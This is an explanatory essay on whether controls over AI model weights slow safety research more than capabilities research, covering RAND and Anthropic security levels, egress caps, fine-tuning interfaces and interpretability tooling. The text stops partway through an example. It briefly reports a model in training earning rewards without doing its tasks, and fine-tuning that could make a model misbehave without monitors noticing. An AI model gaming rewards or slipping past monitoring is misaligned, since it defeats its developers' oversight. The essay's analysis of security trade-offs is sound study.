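# Whether restricting access to model weights slows AI safety research more than capabilities research

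## Model weights, the controls around them, and what "slower" means

A large AI model is stored as files of numbers called weights, which training adjusts over weeks or months until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the files can then run the model and alter it. AI companies therefore guard the weights of their strongest models against theft and misuse, and they limit which employees, programs and outside researchers can access them.

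These limits slow researchers down, and people disagree about whether they slow safety research more than capabilities research. Some researchers argue that safety research needs more direct access to the weights. If so, controls meant to reduce the danger from AI also delay research that would reduce it. Safety research here means work on making models behave as their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. It includes alignment, safety evaluation and interpretability, which is the study of how a model's internals produce its outputs. Capabilities research means work on making models more able, faster or cheaper. It includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text; post-training, which shapes its skills and behaviour; and the engineering that makes it run efficiently.

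### Weights, checkpoints and activations

Training takes long enough that engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can return to an earlier version. In February 2026, engineers at Anthropic noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior began. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, so controls on weights have to cover checkpoints too.

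Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change with each prompt, and they contain the information the model has computed about the text. Interpretability researchers spend much of their effort studying them. Activations saved over a large body of text can take up more storage than the weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights pays to run the model but not to train it. In a study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, and may be able to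 infer that from the weights. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. The screening programs stay behind on the company's servers. The trained refusals travel with the weights, but they probably do not last long. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) states that fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples, would likely bypass or remove a model's safeguards with ease. No one can recall a leaked copy, so a single theft is permanent, unlike a single misuse of a supervised service.

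### What a researcher can reach

Developers can offer several levels of access to a model without releasing its weights. The most limited is black-box access, which lets a researcher only send inputs and read outputs. Some interfaces also return the probability the model gave to each token, which helps with measurement but does not expose the model's internals.

A fine-tuning interface gives a researcher more access. The researcher uploads examples, and the company uses them to train the model further on its own machines, which changes the weights. The researcher can then prompt the altered model but never sees its weights.

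White-box access means being able to read or change a model's activations, gradients or weights. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight would change the output. A company can provide some of this access through an interface. The researcher sends a prompt and names a part of the model, and the company's server returns the activations there, or alters them during the run and returns the result. Direct weight access goes further, letting the researcher run their own code on a machine that holds the weights.

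An interface supports only the operations its builders thought of. A researcher with direct access to the weights can test an unusual idea the same day, while one with only an interface may first have to persuade an engineer to add a function. Direct access is also what security teams fear most, because code that can read the weights for an experiment can also copy them.

### RAND's five security levels

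RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, each based on the strongest attacker it should probably stop. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current employees of leading AI companies, and then drew up a sample list of measures for each level. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND adds on access to weights |
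|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated machines; contact with weights only through an interface that hinders copying; approval by several people |
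| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; output limits built into hardware; special hardware for every external interface |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

SL3 is the important step for research. The measures below it mostly concern where copies of the weights are stored and who can log in. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. It also recommends that code handling the weights offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. These restrictions work well for a stable task that thousands of people repeat, such as prompting a model, but badly for exploratory work, where the code is new and often depends on recently published libraries.

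RAND's case that this is tolerable rests on the single premise that most uses of a model do not need flexible read access to the full weights. That is plausible if every use counts equally, since the great majority consist of running the model. But it has little bearing on the minority of uses that do need such access, and people who argue that controls hit safety work hardest are arguing that safety researchers are over-represented in that minority.

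The experts RAND consulted agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND thought better interfaces ease this trade-off considerably. The experts also had a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that hold the weights. Some thought the limits would be a very useful defence and would hardly hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm it. RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity than the levels below it, and judged that SL5 was not achievable in 2024. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the SL5 Task Force, a group drafting a standard for that level, still describes current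 best practice as falling short of SL5.

All of this is expert opinion about research staff in general. RAND did not measure delays, and it did not separate safety researchers from their colleagues when summarising the disputes.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

Anthropic is a useful example because it has described its controls in more detail than RAND's general lists do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing severe risks, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, the company activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4, before it had decided whether the model required them. These protections included more than 100 new security controls.

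RAND's SL3 is meant to hold against insiders, whereas Anthropic designed ASL-3 against criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, meaning employees who have no access to the systems that process weights. Employees who have such access, or can request it for a limited time, fall outside the design. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly change that risk. Controls designed to stop researchers with weight access from stealing the weights would probably hinder their work more than the ASL-3 controls do.

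Two-party control is the control that researchers with direct access to the weights encounter most often. Anyone who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, state a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The request may take minutes, but the wait for approval depends on who is available. Permission expires automatically, so an experiment that outlasts it needs another approval. Researchers who only prompt the model through an internal service don't need this approval.

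How many researchers request access to weights depends on the alternatives. In non-binding plans from October 2024, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) planned to give researchers good tools "without direct access to model weights". Teams would seldom notice two-party control unless those tools omitted their usual operations, in which case they would notice it constantly.

Software allowlisting lets only approved programs run on employees' devices, which blocks a good deal of malware. A researcher who wants to try an unfamiliar program on a work laptop has to get it approved first. This burden falls on whoever changes tools often, with no obvious difference between safety and capabilities staff. Anthropic also added reviews for changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and used Claude to help with routine ones. It said that these reviews protect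 the company "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", but it published no measurements to support this.

The egress cap is the most unusual of the three measures, and Anthropic called it experimental. It limits how fast or how much data may leave the environment where the weights are kept. As Anthropic explained in its public summary, the cap makes the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second, which would give the security team far more time to notice.

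A cap like that barely affects people who work with text, since a million words is roughly six megabytes and takes six seconds to transfer at the slower rate. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to move a terabyte of saved activations to another machine for analysis, because that transfer is hard to distinguish from a theft on the network. The analysis and its software then have to move inside the secure environment. Capabilities teams could also run into the cap, for instance when they move checkpoints between data centres. Anthropic described its 2025 caps as preliminary, expected to tighten them over time, and thought it might eventually have to put weights on networks with no outside connection.

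### What has changed since May 2025

The controls have tightened, although the policy behind them has become less specific. In February 2026, Anthropic's first risk report listed ten notable controls. Besides the three above, these included storage rules that stop anyone from writing weights outside the security perimeter and a requirement that holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. The same month, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer prescribes lists of controls for future models. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that the industry reach security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but does not commit to reaching that level alone.

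In April 2026 Anthropic began a wider security effort that took priority over other work, including research. At the end of August it reported that it had reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The default block is stricter than a cap on outbound traffic, which slows large transfers, because it stops even a small transfer, such as a script fetching a software package from the internet, unless someone has allowed it.

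Anthropic has also considered removing almost all direct access to weights. *Previous goals* (2026) lists a candidate project from February 2026 that would have piloted a system in which all work with models, including internal research and training, went through interfaces instead of raw weights. Anthropic chose instead to build a small mock-up of its main workflows under extreme security, partly to learn how such security would affect productivity. In May its staff doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Anthropic (2026) reported that by 19 October they had built prototype environments, were running workloads in them to test the effect on productivity, and planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon. No company has described anything closer to a direct experiment on how much strict controls reduce productivity, but Anthropic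 gave no figures from it.

### Three meanings of "slower"

"Restrictions slow safety research more" can be true in one sense and false in another. Most simply, it could mean that safety researchers lose more total working hours than capabilities researchers. It could also mean that safety research has a larger slowdown factor, which is the time a body of research takes under a restriction divided by the time it would take without it. Most people in the dispute care instead about how much the restriction reduces the world's chances of preventing harm.

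The first two meanings of "slower" can give opposite answers. In an invented example, access controls take ten hours of a 40-hour week from each of a company's 50 safety researchers and four hours from each of its 500 capabilities researchers. Capabilities research loses 2,000 hours a week and safety research loses 500. But the safety researchers now need 40 hours to do what used to take them 30, a slowdown factor of 1.33, while the factor for the capabilities researchers is 40 divided by 36, or 1.11. Such a case is plausible, since capabilities teams may well be the larger group at a company.

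Slowdown factors themselves mix two kinds of cost. Moving to a secure environment costs something once: rewriting tools, copying data, learning new procedures. Working there costs something on every experiment. Let *F* be the one-time cost, *n* the number of experiments, *t* the time each would take without controls and *c* the time the controls add to each. Then

slowdown factor = (*F* + *n*(*t* + *c*)) / (*nt*) = 1 + *c*/*t* + *F*/(*nt*).

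The last term shrinks as a team does more work in the new environment, but the middle term does not, because it depends on how long each experiment takes. Half an hour of approvals slows a one-hour experiment by a factor of 1.5, before any moving costs, and a three-day training run by a factor of about 1.007. A control that treats every request identically can therefore slow two teams very differently, just because one runs shorter experiments. AI agents increase this difference. If an agent cuts an experiment from an hour to five minutes but a person still takes half an hour to approve it, the approval becomes most of the elapsed time.

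Temporary and permanent security measures can also slow different groups. During its 2026 security effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and rotated researchers out of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the stage of training driven by rewards. These temporary moves mostly took people away from product and capabilities work. The reduction in accounts with standing access and the default block on outbound traffic are permanent, and no published evidence shows whether they slow safety or capabilities research more.

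A delay can add elapsed time without wasting as much effort, because a researcher waiting for approval can write up earlier results. A control may also rule out an experiment altogether, which an average over the whole field hides. An average slowdown factor of 1.1 could mean that everything takes a tenth longer, or that nearly everything proceeds as before and one important line of work has stopped.

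Whether the restriction prevents harm also depends on timing. Suppose a dangerous model is 24 months of capabilities research away, and the safety work needed to handle it would take 22 months. With the slowdown factors from the example, the safety work takes 29.3 months and the dangerous model arrives after 26.7, so a margin of two months becomes a shortfall of nearly three. If the safety work would take only six months, the same factors stretch it to eight, and the margin grows slightly, from 18 months to 18.7. The restriction does harm in the first case and a little good in the second, even though it slows safety research more than capabilities research in both.

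The calculation also depends on who adopts the restriction. If only one company does, its rivals may build the dangerous model on the original schedule, in which case each month of delay to safety research shortens the margin by a month. Anthropic used a similar argument in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to take some safety measures regardless of what competitors do, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The controls can also keep a dangerous model from arriving sooner by preventing theft, since a thief who obtains a leading model's weights immediately gains the results of years of capabilities research. A restriction that slows safety research by a third could still be worthwhile if it prevents such a theft, so comparing slowdown factors alone cannot settle whether it is worth adopting.

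## Which kinds of research need the weights

Many researchers at an AI company could do their jobs without access to the weights of its strongest model. Someone designing a better training algorithm can test it on a small model, but someone who wants to know how the strongest model reaches its answers has to examine that model. If a larger share of safety research than of capabilities research depends on the strongest model, restricting access to its weights will slow safety research more.

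Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in a January 2025 post, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, that security strong enough to stop the leading state hacking groups "may have a stronger effect on safety research" than on capabilities research. He also thought people in the field badly underestimated how much it would slow both.

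Braun argues that a company cannot let many people run many kinds of experiments on its latest model without greatly raising the risk of theft. Yet he thinks safety researchers need that wide access because nobody has a general theory of how to align an AI system, and nobody may have one for years. Instead, they learn by experimenting on the most capable model available, such as by testing how it responds to a training method meant to make it safer or by looking for holes in the system that monitors it. He named three areas where research works this way: monitoring; control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it worked against its developers; and scalable oversight, which helps people supervise models on tasks that are hard to check.

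Braun also listed the frictions that any researcher would meet under strict security:

- Researchers wait for approval to run an experiment or use a tool, and wait again when a false alarm locks their workspace.
- The company forbids some experiments, for instance those that export a lot of data, because the data might reveal too much about the weights. He expected interpretability to suffer most from this.
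- Researchers cannot freely use the newest models as assistants until the company trusts those models. He thought this cost small in early 2025 but large once models match human AI researchers.
- Fewer colleagues know enough to discuss an idea, and fewer results arrive from other teams.
- Morale drops as teams separate and security keeps interrupting people.

Most of these frictions would slow a pre-training engineer as much as a safety researcher. The export limit is an exception, since interpretability produces unusually large files. The reliance on the newest model is another, but using a model doesn't require holding its weights. Someone looking for flaws in a monitoring system has to prompt the model many times and may want to fine-tune it, but doesn't need a copy. Braun's argument therefore applies better to limits on how many people may use a new model at all than to controls on the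 weights. He gave a personal opinion and no measurements. He also did not oppose strict security, and considered slower research a minor drawback for a company building something that could cause extreme harm.

### Sorting research by the access it needs

Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines, lets customers train a model without holding its weights. In *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* (October 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked which research inside AI companies could move to an interface like Tinker and which could not. Redwood had used Tinker before its release.

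He thought a flexible fine-tuning interface would serve most research on reinforcement learning algorithms, new training environments, and how training affects a model's personality. Some other work needs closer access to a model, but not to a dangerous one. Performance engineers, who make models train and run faster, can usually work with an early checkpoint. Pre-training researchers mostly experiment on small models, and people who study new optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights, can do the same. He thought this group might also include research on quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model takes less memory and costs less to run. That left interpretability as the main kind of research that needs close access to the weights of the strongest models.

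Shlegeris concluded that most machine learning research at AI companies, perhaps the vast majority, might not need the weights of powerful models. He was arguing that companies could restrict access with little disruption to research, but his classification also supports the claim that restrictions slow safety research more. Most of the work he thought could be done without those weights is capabilities research, and the main exception is safety research. However, he also expected that studies of how training affects a model's personality, which are alignment research, could easily be done without them.

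Researchers may also work directly with the weights out of habit rather than need. Shlegeris guessed that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading companies do it with scripts on machines that hold the weights. If he is right, a company that suddenly imposed strict controls would disrupt many capabilities researchers who could do their work through the right interface instead. Their delay would mostly come from the switch itself, while an interpretability team would be slowed for as long as the controls lasted. The switch may also have a lasting effect on capabilities research. Shlegeris was unsure whether training through an interface uses computing power less efficiently, and efficiency matters most to the people who run the largest experiments.

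His list is based on his own knowledge of the field. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, instead recorded the kind of access researchers had used in 66 papers. They started with the safety papers that five AI organisations had published since 2020 and added relevant papers that cited them. They also interviewed 12 AI researchers. Almost every paper involved prompting a model, but the papers differed in what else the researchers did.

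None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on a company's public interface. Interpretability researchers read and changed models' internals far more often than other safety researchers did, and worked on activations slightly more often than on other internals. Almost three quarters of the 19 alignment papers involved fine-tuning, and none relied only on an interface. Of the 15 evaluation papers, five used only an interface and three more used one for part of the work.

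In 2023, alignment research looked almost as dependent on weights as interpretability research did, in large part because the interfaces of the time offered little control over fine-tuning. A fine-tuning service as flexible as Tinker removes most of that dependence. Interpretability researchers instead need a way to look inside the model while it runs.

The table lists the minimum access a researcher needs for each kind of work. The capabilities rows mostly follow Shlegeris, and the safety rows mostly follow Bucknall and Trager.

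| Research task | Least access needed | Will a small model or early checkpoint do? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Reading and changing activations; sometimes gradients or weights | Sometimes, but not for abilities that only the strongest models have |
| Behavioural evaluation | Prompts and outputs; sometimes fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities | No, because the aim is to test a particular model |
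| Post-training | A flexible fine-tuning interface | Often, for developing a method; the final training needs the real model |
| Pre-training | Full control over the model in the experiment | Yes, for most experiments; the main training run produces the real weights |
| Quantization | Reading and changing weights | Perhaps, though the result may not carry over to the finished model |
| Performance engineering | Running new code on the machines that train or run a model | Usually |

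Behavioural evaluation and interpretability both depend on the newest model, so Braun's point about probing it applies to both. Of the two, only interpretability also requires access to the model's internals. Pre-training research, by contrast, requires complete control over a model, but a small one is enough for most purposes.

Even interpretability research does not always need a company's private weights. In Bucknall and Trager's count, nine of the 25 interpretability papers used only openly available models. But a weaker open model may not be able to do what a researcher wants to explain. One interviewee gave the example of variable binding, in which a user tells a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then uses *x* and *y* in their place. GPT-4 managed this easily, but the large open models of 2023 struggled, and the interviewee doubted that it was worth explaining how a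 model does something it can hardly do. Open models have improved greatly since then, so that example is dated. The same problem still applies to any ability that the newest models have and open models lack, and those abilities are often the ones that worry safety researchers most.

### Safety work that needs only prompts

Much safety research studies behaviour. Researchers send a model inputs and read its outputs to test whether it deceives its users, helps with a dangerous request, or acts differently when it seems unobserved. Strict controls on weights, such as Anthropic's two-party control, hardly affect this work.

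Bucknall and Trager's interviewees agreed that prompting was enough for many evaluations, and one thought it could still lead to plenty of easy discoveries. Seven of the 12 mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, and much of the research on those abilities was also behavioural. A safety department of mostly evaluators could therefore lose less time to weight controls than a capabilities department.

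Prompting may not remain enough for evaluation. The same interviewees wanted to understand systems more fully than behaviour alone allows, and expected interpretability to become especially valuable for evaluation if its methods matured. Fine-tuning already helps, because a little training may reveal an ability that a model does not show when prompted.

Recent guidance for outside evaluators also ties deeper access to greater risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access, matched to what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "appropriate" access. Black-box access, with little information about the model, might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. An intermediate level, with substantial information, might suit a release much more capable than the last. The highest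 level combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Under this scheme, the models that need the deepest evaluation are the ones a company has most reason to restrict, so the share of safety work that needs more than prompts would rise as models become more capable.

### Capabilities work that needs the finished weights

Quantization, about which Shlegeris said only "maybe," requires the finished model's weights at least for testing. Storing weights with fewer digits introduces small errors, and how much they matter depends on the particular weights, so a method that does little harm to an early checkpoint may damage the model the company plans to release. Some of the work of serving a model, which means running it for users, also requires the finished weights. Engineers can write most of the serving software using a checkpoint of the same size and shape, but they need the finished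 model to find its faults.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the SL5 Task Force (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is the most detailed public plan for strict security. It would keep the strongest models in isolated "weight enclaves" inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Training, running the model, fine-tuning and interpretability would all have to happen in the enclaves. Only interpretability belongs mainly to safety research, so the list counts against the view that safety researchers have a special need for direct access to weights.

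Interpretability fares worse, though, under the limits on what people may do inside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding there and admit only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Research experiments, including those that AI models write and run themselves, would go into confined environments elsewhere on the network, where code can run before full human review. A researcher could compare two optimizers on a small model in those environments but could not study the strongest model's internals, because its weights are in the enclave.

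The ban on interactive coding slows work most when each step depends on the result of the last. An interpretability researcher often plots some activations, notices something odd, and writes a few new lines of code to look closer. A large training run uses the same code for days or weeks, and its engineers would test that code thoroughly even without the ban. Quantization falls between the two, since engineers try many settings but can often list them in advance.

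Other parts of the draft would hinder capabilities teams more than safety teams. Each enclave would have to sit within a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data can leave it. Larger amounts would have to leave on encrypted storage devices. Companies that train one model across several sites exchange huge amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training might prove infeasible under their rules. They suggest one speculative workaround, in which sites carry out reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day on physical devices. Losing multi-site training would hold back capabilities research in a way that approval queues do not, and would barely affect interpretability research.

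The draft would also require all outside data to pass through a separate staging area, where software screens it for attacks and people review what the software flags. Evaluators would have to screen their test questions too, but pre-training uses far more outside data than any safety project does.

The draft is preliminary, with a goal of readiness by 2028 or 2029, and its drafters did not estimate how long testing and signing would take.

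### Secrets other than weights

A company's know-how can be as valuable as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the organisation's earlier work on weights, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It groups them into insights about pre-training (such as better architectures or cleaner data), post-training, and running models cheaply and well. Capabilities staff work on almost all of these areas daily.

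Such secrets are hard to contain because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop said that a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call. The main defence is to divide staff into compartments, so that few people know everything. RAND set out five levels of protection for insights, parallel to its five levels for weights. At level 3 a company would have formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At level 4 it would restrict travel and remote work, and forbid AI coding assistants that run on outside machines. At level 5 nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might have to live on site.

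Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that at the top two levels the tension between security and productivity is likely to be "more acute" for insights than for weights. They considered the rule against belonging to several compartments especially difficult for AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. For example, the rule would hinder a pre-training researcher who needs to know about data, architecture and optimizers at once.

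Compartments would also hinder safety researchers. They study the finished model, which contains the work of every compartment, and they often need to know how the company made it. Eight of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that missing information about models limited their research. One explained that when a model trained on human feedback shows a worrying behaviour, a researcher without the training data cannot tell whether the model copied the behaviour or developed it by generalising from something else. In another case, an author based an explanation on the assumption that a model had been trained on human feedback, and learned after publication that it had not. The interviewees were mostly academics outside the companies, but a strict system of compartments would put a company's own safety staff in a similar position.

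A company can protect its weights and its research insights to different degrees. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagrees with people who think that defending AI systems against sophisticated states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers weights in particular worth protecting. RAND noted that a company might reasonably aim for security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. That combination is the most likely to slow safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities staff would keep sharing ideas almost as freely as before, while the strict controls would fall on work that needs the weights.

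### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. Let *s* be the share of a team's working time, before any controls, that goes to tasks needing direct weight access, and let *k* be the factor by which controls lengthen those tasks. Then

slowdown = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*.

The first part is the unaffected work, and the second is the work that takes longer. Every input below is an assumption, because nobody has published measurements of *s* or *k*.

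If controls doubled the time that tasks using the weights take (*k* = 2), an interpretability team that spends 60% of its time on such tasks (*s* = 0.6) would take 1.6 times as long to do its work. A 40-hour week of work would take 64 hours, because 24 of those hours would become 48 and the other 16 would stay the same. A team that develops reinforcement learning algorithms and spends 10% of its time on such tasks (*s* = 0.1) would take only 1.1 times as long.

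This comparison uses two hand-picked teams, which makes the case that restrictions slow safety research more look strong. Whole departments include many people who never touch the weights. If a quarter of safety staff have *s* = 0.6 and the rest, mostly evaluators, have 0.05, the department's average share is about 0.19 and its slowdown is 1.19. If a quarter of capabilities staff have *s* = 0.8, because they quantize and serve finished models or look after the main training run, and the rest have 0.05, their department's slowdown is 1.24. In this example, restrictions slow capabilities research more.

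Small changes in the mix of staff reverse the ranking again. Interpretability made up 25 of the 66 safety papers that Bucknall and Trager collected. Papers are a poor guide to staff numbers, and these date from before mid-2023, but a safety department with the same share of its staff in interpretability (38%) would have a slowdown of 1.26. Shlegeris expected early checkpoints and small models to be enough for most people working on capabilities, so the figure of a quarter of staff may be too high. With a tenth, the capabilities slowdown drops to about 1.13.

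| Assumed department | Average *s* | Slowdown when *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, 25% of staff at 0.6, the rest at 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| Safety, 38% of staff at 0.6, the rest at 0.05 | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| Capabilities, 25% of staff at 0.8, the rest at 0.05 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| Capabilities, 10% of staff at 0.8, the rest at 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

Using the same *k* for every team is also unrealistic, because the same control lengthens a short task by a larger factor than a long one. If all code must pass an hour of testing and signing before it reaches the weights, a ten-minute analysis of activations takes 70 minutes, so *k* = 7 and the interpretability team's slowdown rises from 1.6 to 4.6. A four-hour test of a quantized model takes five hours, so *k* = 1.25 and a quantization team with *s* = 0.8 has a slowdown of 1.2.

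Researchers would adapt, for instance by sending six short analyses for testing together. That reduces *k* to 2, but the researcher has to choose all six before seeing any results. Smaller differences in *k* can also matter. With the first pair of departments above, and *k* = 2 for safety, restricting access slows safety research more than capabilities research once *k* for capabilities falls below about 1.8.

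The formula measures hours of work, which can be a poor guide to when a result arrives. If a company will not release a model until its interpretability team has finished an assessment, the release date depends on that team's slowdown of 1.6, rather than the department's average. The same applies to a capabilities department that cannot launch a model until the people who serve it have finished their work.

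Researchers also switch projects when they lack access, as several of the academics whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed had done. An interpretability researcher who studies a small model because the strongest one is unavailable may show no slowdown, even though the original question goes unanswered.

Companies can reduce the slowdown by reducing either the share of work that needs the weights or the delay on each task. The extra time is *s* × (*k* − 1), so halving either one has the same effect. If an interface could replace direct access for half of the interpretability team's work with the weights, *s* would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the slowdown from 1.6 to 1.3. Halving the delay on each task, so that *k* falls from 2 to 1.5, would also bring the slowdown to 1.3.

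## Studying a model's internals without holding its weights

Interpretability researchers work mostly with activations, which an interface can provide without giving them the weights. How far they can avoid strict security depends partly on the amount of data they need, because activations take up far more space than the text that produces them.

### Activations and egress caps

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use. In a large model, the list might have 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 20 kilobytes, while the token itself takes about four bytes as text. One million activations from a single layer come to 20 gigabytes. That might be enough to train a probe, a small classifier that checks activations for something specific, such as signs that the model is lying.

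Training a sparse autoencoder takes much more data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large set, and people can often tell what the features represent. Researchers commonly train one on 500 million activations or more, and 500 million take up 10 terabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one to two terabytes, at one or two bytes per weight.

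The table shows how long various files would take to transfer out of a secure environment at one megabyte per second. The first three sizes are illustrative. A loss curve records how wrong a model's predictions were at each step of training.

| Data | Size | Time to leave at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve for 100,000 training steps | 1 MB | 1 second |
| 10,000 sampled answers of 1,000 words each | 60 MB | 1 minute |
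| Finished sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features | 4 GB | 67 minutes |
| One million activations | 20 GB | 5.6 hours |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model, two bytes each | 2 TB | 23 days |
| 500 million activations | 10 TB | 116 days |

Raising the cap on outbound transfer speed would not help. The 10 terabytes of activations are five times the size of the two-terabyte model, so a cap that let the activations out in a day would let the weights out in under five hours. Researchers who develop training methods mostly need samples and loss curves, which transfer almost immediately.

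The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies on the same difference in size. It limits the data leaving a weight enclave, on the assumption that the protected models are much larger than anything that needs to come out. That assumption fails for anyone who wants to export the training data for a sparse autoencoder, and the draft requires other controls in such cases. Thiergart and colleagues suggest either keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave or shrinking the results before they leave.

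Some interpretability results can be reduced to a small file. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They compared the models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning, and found that the differences revealed the subject. Averaging those differences over thousands of texts would produce one list of numbers per token position, or about 100 kilobytes for five positions.

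Averaging can shrink the training data for sparse autoencoders too. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, writing in Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, averaged the activations over each whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. They wanted fewer features to interpret, but the method would also reduce the data. With turns of 500 tokens, it would reduce 500 million activations to one million averages, and 10 terabytes to 20 gigabytes. Averaging loses detail about individual tokens, which some questions require.

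Security teams have another reason to keep large collections of activations in-house. A model computes its activations using its weights, so a large enough collection reveals something about the weights as well as the text. A cap that blocks the transfer of such a collection therefore serves part of its purpose, even when the person asking for the data is honest.

The analysis therefore has to run beside the activations, and researchers need some way to direct it on machines they cannot freely use.

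### Tinker

Companies offered fine-tuning through interfaces before Tinker, but their customers supplied examples and had to accept the company's training algorithm. Tinker splits training into smaller operations that customers can combine into algorithms of their own. The operations act on a LoRA, a small set of added weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the layer uses

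*W* + *AB*ᵀ

in place of *W*. If *A* and *B* have 16 columns each, they hold 320,000 numbers between them, compared with 100 million in *W*.

Redwood Research described the operations when Tinker came out. A customer who wants to train a model by reinforcement learning would use them like this:

1. The customer asks the server to attach a new LoRA to a chosen model. The LoRA stays on the server.
2. The customer calls `sample` to get the model's answers to some prompts, and scores the answers on their own computer.
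3. The customer calls `forward_backward`, sending the text and a loss function, which is a rule for measuring how far the outputs are from what the customer wants. The server runs the model, works out how each LoRA weight affects the loss, and stores the result.
4. The customer calls `optim_step`, and the server uses the stored result to adjust the LoRA.
5. The customer repeats the steps from `sample` onward, and can download the LoRA at the end.

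Only text, scores and small files cross the network. The original weights never change, so the server can process requests from many customers together on one copy of the model. Tinker could also support training all the weights, but customers could then no longer share one copy.

Tinker hides the model's architecture from customers and does not run their code on the machines that hold the weights. Shlegeris saw two remaining dangers. An attacker could try to break into the server, which he thought far easier to defend than a cluster where every researcher can load the weights. A researcher could also use permitted training to make a model behave badly without the monitoring systems noticing, and he did not know whether anyone could prevent or detect that.

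Interpretability researchers gain almost nothing from such a service, because none of its operations returns or changes an activation.

### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

NNsight is a free software package for experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service built by a team based at Northeastern University, runs those experiments on large models that it keeps loaded. The system is the subject of a paper by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), *NNsight and NDIF*. Their main example uses a Llama model with eight billion parameters and the prompt "The truth is the". Three neurons in one of the model's middle layers affect whether it continues with "truth" or with "lie", and a researcher can test them as follows:

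1. The researcher writes a few lines of code that set the three neurons to 10 and save the model's output.
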